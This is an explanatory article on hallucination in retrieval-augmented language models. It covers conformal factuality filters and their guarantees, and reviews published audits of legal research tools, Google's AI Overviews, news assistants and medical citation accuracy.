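Suppose an engineer has labelled nine answers. Two contain no false claims, and the highest-scoring false claims in the other seven received 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.63 and 0.91. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth score is 0.63. The example below uses invented scores to show what the filter would do to a new answer to the football question.

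| Claim | True? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juninho joined the Galaxy in 2013 | Yes | 0.95 | Kept |
| Juninho came from São Paulo | Yes | 0.88 | Kept |
| Juninho is a midfielder | Yes | 0.59 | Deleted |
| São Paulo has won 14 international titles | No | 0.52 | Deleted |

The filter removes the incorrect claim about the number of titles, but it can't supply the correct number. It also removes a true claim that scored low. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold would be 0.91, and only the first claim would survive. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule requires the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the filter deletes everything. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled answers.

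### What the guarantee means

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{all kept claims are factual}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information. In the example, if the nine labelled answers and the new one are ranked from lowest to highest by the score of their highest-scoring false claim, the new answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It falls in the first eight with probability 8/10. In those cases the threshold is at least as high as the score of its highest-scoring false claim, so the filter deletes every false claim in the answer.

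The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. With random scores, though, the threshold would have to be very high, and the filter would delete most true claims along with the false ones. A better scorer lets the filter keep more of the answer at the same level of risk.

The probability is also an average over questions, so it doesn't apply to each question or topic separately. If questions about famous and obscure people were equally common, a filter with a 90% guarantee could leave false claims in none of the answers about famous people but in one in five of the answers about obscure people. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version of the guarantee that holds within each group of questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes another extension that addresses the same weakness. Both need someone to decide which groups matter,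 and a group's average can still hide failures within that group.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, since it contains nothing false. A program that deleted every claim would meet any target, so the guarantee doesn't rule out useless or empty replies.

The labels determine what counts as "factual". If people or models label the examples by comparing claims with a retrieved passage, the guarantee concerns grounding, and a claim supported by an outdated passage can still be false. Labelling errors also affect the guarantee. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a small model, GPT-5 nano, labelled the claims. On a sample of 200 claims, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time.

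Rewriting an answer after filtering it can also undo the guarantee, which covers only the claims that went through the filter. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that claims in an answer often depend on one another, so deleting some can leave the rest incomplete or unhelpful. Programs often have a language model rewrite the remaining claims as fluent text, and that model may invent new ones. The same problem arises in a revision loop that filters an answer and then asks the model to improve it.

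In Mohri and Hashimoto's own experiments with GPT-4, their filter raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% on maths problems. They report that the filter kept most of the claims. Later tests have had less encouraging results.

### Shifted data and plausible errors

Chen and colleagues tested the filter with reference text that contained the information needed for an answer, so bad search results couldn't explain its failures. They first broke the assumption that labelled and new answers come from the same source by setting a threshold with 50 examples written by GPT-4, which they compared with a threshold set with 50 examples written by the model under test, Qwen3-4B. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of filtered answers free of false claims fell below the target, particularly at high targets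 and on maths problems. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they no longer did so when the researchers changed the model. Changing only the model, and not the questions or reference text, can therefore invalidate a threshold.

They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and the researchers kept only those that the model judged it might have produced itself. Reliability fell further below the target as the share of false claims rose. On maths problems, where changing a single number is enough to make a claim false, replacing even 10% of the true claims reduced reliability severely.

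Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee when their proportion matched that in the test. But this raised the threshold so much that far more answers came out empty. An engineer would also have to know the proportion in advance, and the filter fell short of its target when the guess was too low.

These false claims were artificial, but a revision loop may produce similar ones. If feedback pushes the model towards wording that scores highly, the revised answers will contain more high-scoring false claims than the first answers did. A threshold set on first answers would then be too low. Setting it on labelled final answers from the loop would avoid this.

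Computation was less of an obstacle. On biographies, small entailment models kept about as much correct information as much larger language models used as scorers. Chen and colleagues report that the entailment models needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Their table shows a smaller gap for a single call, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using about 29 times as much computation as the smallest entailment model. If the larger model scored each claim five times, as in several of their tests, it would use almost 150 times as much. The entailment models did worse on maths, keeping fewer claims than the language models. Using a bigger language model did not reliably help. In one comparison, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the version with 32 billion.

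### How many questions still get an answer

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measures how much the filter removes when a current model, GPT-6 Luna, runs its own searches. The model could search Wikipedia up to three times before writing an answer. It then split the answer into claims, and the program filtered them. The table gives the results on Natural Questions. An answer counts towards coverage if at least one claim remains after filtering, and as fully supported if the evidence supports every remaining claim.

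| Target | Coverage | Fully supported, among non-empty answers | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 98% |

The last column follows from the other two. If $c$ is coverage and $q$ is the share of non-empty answers that are fully supported, overall support is

$$(1-c) + cq$$

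At the 95% target this is $0.828 + 0.172 \times 0.891 = 0.981$, or about 98%. Most of that figure comes from the 83 out of 100 questions that get an empty answer. Another 15 get a fully supported answer, and 2 get one with an unsupported claim. Without the filter, 65 would get a fully supported answer and 35 a faulty one. The filter cuts the number of faulty answers from 35 to 2, but it also removes at least 50 of the 65 good ones. Some of the 15 that remain may have lost the claim that answered the question.

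Less coverage was lost on two other sets of questions. At the same target, coverage was 36% on HotpotQA and 51% on TriviaQA, and about 95% of the non-empty answers in each set were fully supported. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a related study by the same researchers, used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed search procedure. With the 95% target, overall support was again 96% to 97%, and coverage was between 10% and 51%.

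These percentages rest on very little data. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each set, 30 to choose the threshold and 30 to test it. They repeated the split 100 times, but always with the same 60 answers, so the repetition doesn't make up for the small sample. At the 95% target, only about five of the 30 test answers were non-empty in a typical split. The rule also picks the highest of the 30 noted scores, so one false claim with an unusually high score can set the threshold for every answer. GPT-6 Luna labelled its own claims, so "supported" means that the model judged its own claim to be supported.

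The scorer may be partly responsible for the low coverage. It multiplies two similarities, one between a passage and the query that found it and one between the passage and the claim, and takes the highest product. This tests whether a claim is on topic more than whether it is true. The claim that the museum opened in 1987 would probably score about as high as the correct claim that it opened in 1986, so a threshold high enough to remove the false claim would remove the correct one too. Rehman and Yeh tested no other scorer, so their results can't show how much coverage an entailment model would have saved.

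A simple check that accepts or rejects whole answers involves the same trade-off. Iyengar analysed a software agent that tried to fix faults in real programs, with a language model as the checker. When the agent had one attempt per fault, it solved 32.5% of faults without a check and 25.1% with one, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. A lenient check worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more. How strict a check should be therefore depends on whether the system can try again and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

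### Guaranteeing the evidence instead

The same mathematics can guarantee something weaker than the truth of an answer. Jenkins and Cardei used it to choose which passages to show a reader beside a claim. For each claim, their program returns one set of passages that seem to support it and another that seem to contradict it. If the search found any supporting passages, the probability that the first set includes at least one of them is at least $1-\alpha$. The second set has the same guarantee for contradicting passages. The reader can then compare the two sets, so the program doesn't have to delete the claim.

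In the main test, 1,196 claims had passages on both sides. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the theory guarantees that both sets will include a valid passage at least 90% of the time, and they did for 92.1% of the claims. On a different collection of claims, FEVER, the inclusion rate fell as much as 12.7 points short of its target, so this guarantee also depends on examples that resemble the real task. The guarantee doesn't cover the program's verdict on whether a claim is supported, which depends on the scorer's accuracy. If the search missed the relevant passages, the program could still give a confident verdict based on irrelevant ones.

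## Audits of products that answer from retrieved sources

Most people use retrieval through a finished product, such as a search engine or a legal database, whose maker discloses little about how it works. Outsiders can enter a question and judge the answer and its linked sources, but they usually can't see which passages the model received or whether a checker rejected an earlier draft, and they can't replace the retriever to see what changes. Audits can show how often the whole product fails, which the controlled experiments can't, but they are much less able to show why.

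### Legal research tools

LexisNexis, which runs one of the two dominant legal databases in the United States, launched an assistant called Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in its announcement. A few months later, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said retrieval had cut hallucination in the company's own tool "to nearly zero".

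Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which was first posted in 2024 and later published in a law journal. They publicly registered 202 questions before running any, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, such as who wrote the opinion, and 22 had a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

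They pasted each question into the product and graded the answer by hand, first for correctness and then for whether its citations supported it. These are their labels for possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
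| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than usual, because they also require the source to be valid law for the question. They would count a faithful summary of an overruled case as hallucinated, even though it would be grounded in the usual sense. A fourth rater regraded 48 answers without seeing the original labels, and matched them on 85.4% of the answers.

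| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17% |

The published shares in the last row add up to only 98%. GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three products. But Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate low mainly by not giving full answers. If we leave out incomplete answers, 45% to 47% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

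The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more. The commercial products may also have used different models. According to its launch announcement, Lexis+ AI used several models, including one that Anthropic and LexisNexis had fine-tuned for legal work, so it was more than a fixed model with a search engine.

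Few of the errors were invented cases like those that have embarrassed lawyers in court. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. In another answer, it applied a standard for abortion law that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The linked case described the old standard, but it was real and had not been overturned, so a check for only those two things would have passed the citation.

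A user has to read the cited case to catch such an error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also said that both companies' tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

### The companies' replies

The first version of the Stanford study left out Westlaw's main AI tool. LawNext (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers' repeated requests for access, so they had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and checklists. Thomson Reuters objected that it had never meant that product for research into cases and statutes and had designed it to decline such questions. This reasonably explains why 62% of the product's answers were incomplete. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other two. Its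 answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

In its second reply, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday queries, so both figures could be right. But the company published only the overall result of its tests, so outsiders can't check how hard its questions were or what it counted as an error.

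LexisNexis replied that it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company told Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink. By that definition, the citation to the case by the wrong judge counted as hallucination-free. The promise covers whether a source exists, which a program can check against a database, but lawyers also need to know whether the source supports the claim.

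### Later tests of legal tools

Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024, and both companies have since released new versions. The old error rates may not apply to those versions, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out.

The closest later test, Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), covers neither company. Vals, a firm that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and 6 points more than ChatGPT for the quality of the cited sources. ChatGPT could search the web, so this compares two kinds of retrieval. Access to legal databases seems to have improved the citations without making the answers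 more accurate.

Vals let companies withdraw before publication, so the published results probably overstate how well products on the market perform overall. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers.

Newer tools from the two large companies did poorly on a narrower task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the features that the companies advertise for comparing the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular unemployment insurance rules.

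| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI found most of the rules that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made fewer false claims but missed 71% of the rules. When the researchers repeated 24 questions on Lexis+ AI, asking about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

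Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, the winner. The researchers had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters. Government lawyers compiled the answer key over about six months, but 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives were real provisions that they had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues made the full correction only for STARA, so that figure isn't comparable with the other two. In a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw AI, only five were correct, so a corrected key would probably not have raised its accuracy much.

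Court records show that errors from current products reach judges. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, although every authority it cited was real. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes another federal case, from October 2026, in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucination, 1,264 of them from 2026. These records can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Afane and colleagues also note that most of the reported incidents came from general chatbots.

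### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short generated answers, with links, that appear above ordinary search results. The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to test them and published the results in April 2026, in an article that The Star reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 for the most complex questions. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. According to the article, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

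Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), describes the second pair of figures differently. They are shares of all the answers, not just the correct ones, and cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi could collect the overview and all its cited text in both rounds.

| Answers to the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
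| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The figure also rises as a share of correct answers, from about 42% to 60%. The increase amounts to about 30 answers out of 158, too many to attribute to chance. But the 158 questions are under 4% of the full set and may not be typical of it. The result was similar in a larger sample of 1,609 overviews from the Gemini 3 round, where 57% of the correct answers contained an unsupported claim.

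Language models did most of the grading. GPT-5 compared each overview with the reference answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's own unreleased model, judged whether the cited text supported each claim. People checked the judges on small samples, including one of 25 correct overviews, but samples that small could miss some of the judges' mistakes. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi and advertises it in the write-up.

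In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), a Google spokesperson objects that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" known for errors, and Google adds that the questions don't reflect what people search for. The questions came from SimpleQA, a factual benchmark for which OpenAI kept only questions that had made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o hallucinate, so they are harder than ordinary searches. On the complaint about errors, Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a version Google corrected differ by about 3 points. Errors in the answer key are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 9% of answers graded wrong. They affect the support figures even less, because those come from comparing each claim with the cited text.

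A more serious weakness is that Oumi couldn't see what text Gemini had received. It assumed that the model received the title, address and linked fragment of each cited page. Google's system may have used other parts of those pages, or pages it didn't cite. "Unsupported" here means the cited fragments did not support the claim. The full pages might still support it, but a reader who follows the links would have to search for the evidence.

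The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is much less reliable than the test results. It comes from multiplying the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year. But Ortiz points out that not every search produces an overview, and an error rate on questions chosen for their difficulty may overstate the rate on everyday ones.

One error in the test closely resembles the museum example used earlier to show the weakness of word overlap. The overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another case, the system found the right page but misread it. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but reported no record of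 his induction.

### News and medicine

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much larger human review, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

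Journalists are well placed to notice when a news report has been misused, and Google's objection to one AI grading another doesn't apply to a review by people. But the broadcasters have a stake in how assistants credit their work. A "significant problem" also covers more than a false answer, so the 45% can't be compared with Oumi's 9%.

A 2025 paper in *Nature Communications* introduced SourceCheckup, a program that splits answers to health questions into statements and checks each against its cited source. The researchers used 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. A language model made these judgements, and doctors checked a sample. Oumi found a similar share for AI Overviews, where the cited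 text did not support 33% of claims. Unsupported statements can still be true, so neither figure is an error rate.

### Why correctness and support can diverge

An answer drawn faithfully from good pages would be both correct and supported. The two scores for AI Overviews differ partly because Oumi graded different amounts of text for each. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained, but it counted as fully supported only if the cited text backed every claim. The overviews in the larger sample made about three claims each. If every claim independently had a 67% chance of support, 45% of two-claim answers would be fully supported, but only 20% of four-claim answers. A model that added more background to its answers could therefore get a lower support score even if each claim was just as reliable. Webb doesn't report whether the overviews got longer.

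A newer model may also have learned more facts in training. If the search returns a poor page, the model can use those facts to answer correctly and still link to the page, which gives the user a better answer but makes it harder to check. This is why "Chen" was true but unsupported in the example of the town's mayor.

An answer supported by its source can still be false if the source is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he beat other technology journalists. A day later, Google named him first among journalists known for competitive eating and cited the victory.

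A product can also choose its citations after writing the text. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool did this and left out cases marked as overruled. In several answers, it stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Omitting the citation removes a misleading link but leaves the false statement in place, and the user loses the best clue that it is false.

### Features that detect and rewrite unsupported text

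Some companies sell the checking step as a separate service. In September 2024 Microsoft added a correction feature to the groundedness detection in Azure AI Content Safety, a set of tools for developers. It works much like one round of LLM-Augmenter's revision loop:

1. The developer's program sends the service a model's answer and the documents that the answer should be based on.
2. A detector marks any text that the documents do not support.
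3. If the developer has switched correction on, a language model compares each marked sentence with the documents.
4. The model rewrites the sentence to match them, or may remove it if they contain nothing related to it.

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an answer gives a patient's name as Kevin, but the source gives it as Jane. The service returns the sentence with the name changed to Jane. This is more specific than LLM-Augmenter's stock message because the detector locates the error before the rewrite begins.

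Microsoft has said that the feature aligns text with the supplied documents but does not solve the problem of accuracy. If the patient's name really were Kevin and the record were wrong, the service would replace the correct name with a false one. The developer is still responsible for supplying accurate, current documents, and the language model that rewrites the sentence can also make mistakes.

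### Tracing an error to its cause

The legal products listed the documents they retrieved for users, so Magesh and colleagues could look for likely causes of hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 61% involved faulty reasoning, often about documents that seemed relevant. One answer could have several causes, so the shares overlap.

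Explanations of these products' errors are informed guesses. For example, when asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. The excerpt passed to the model may have left out which court the case concerned, or the model may have ignored that information. Engineers would need a different fix for each cause, and the list of retrieved documents doesn't show which cause is responsible.

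Comparing two versions of a product is no more conclusive. Google upgraded the model between Oumi's two rounds, but it could also have changed how it ranks pages, what the prompt instructs or how it attaches links, and the web changed too. Even two identical searches made seconds apart can produce different overviews.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) show in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* how much one hidden component can affect hallucination. They tested legal RAG systems built from known components on 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law and 168 about a national civil code in French. The table gives the share of answers automatically judged to contain at least one hallucinated claim. BM25 retrieves text by matching words, and E5 by comparing vectors.

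| Model | Retriever | Data protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | E5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BM25 | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | E5 | 48.3% | 32.1% |

Changing the retriever from BM25 to E5 raised GPT-5's rate on the civil code from 8.3% to 22.0%, but lowered Llama's from 45.8% to 32.1%. So even an auditor who knew which retriever a product used could not predict its effect without also knowing the model.

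Das and colleagues also reported a stricter rate, which counts only answers with a claim that the evidence contradicted. On the data protection law, GPT-5's stricter rate fell from 10.7% with BM25 to 5.3% with E5, although its broader rate rose. This looks like another case of support and correctness changing in different directions, but the two rates may not be comparable. On the civil code, the stricter rate for GPT-5 with BM25 is 16.6%, twice the broader one, which would be impossible if both covered the same claims and used the same test.
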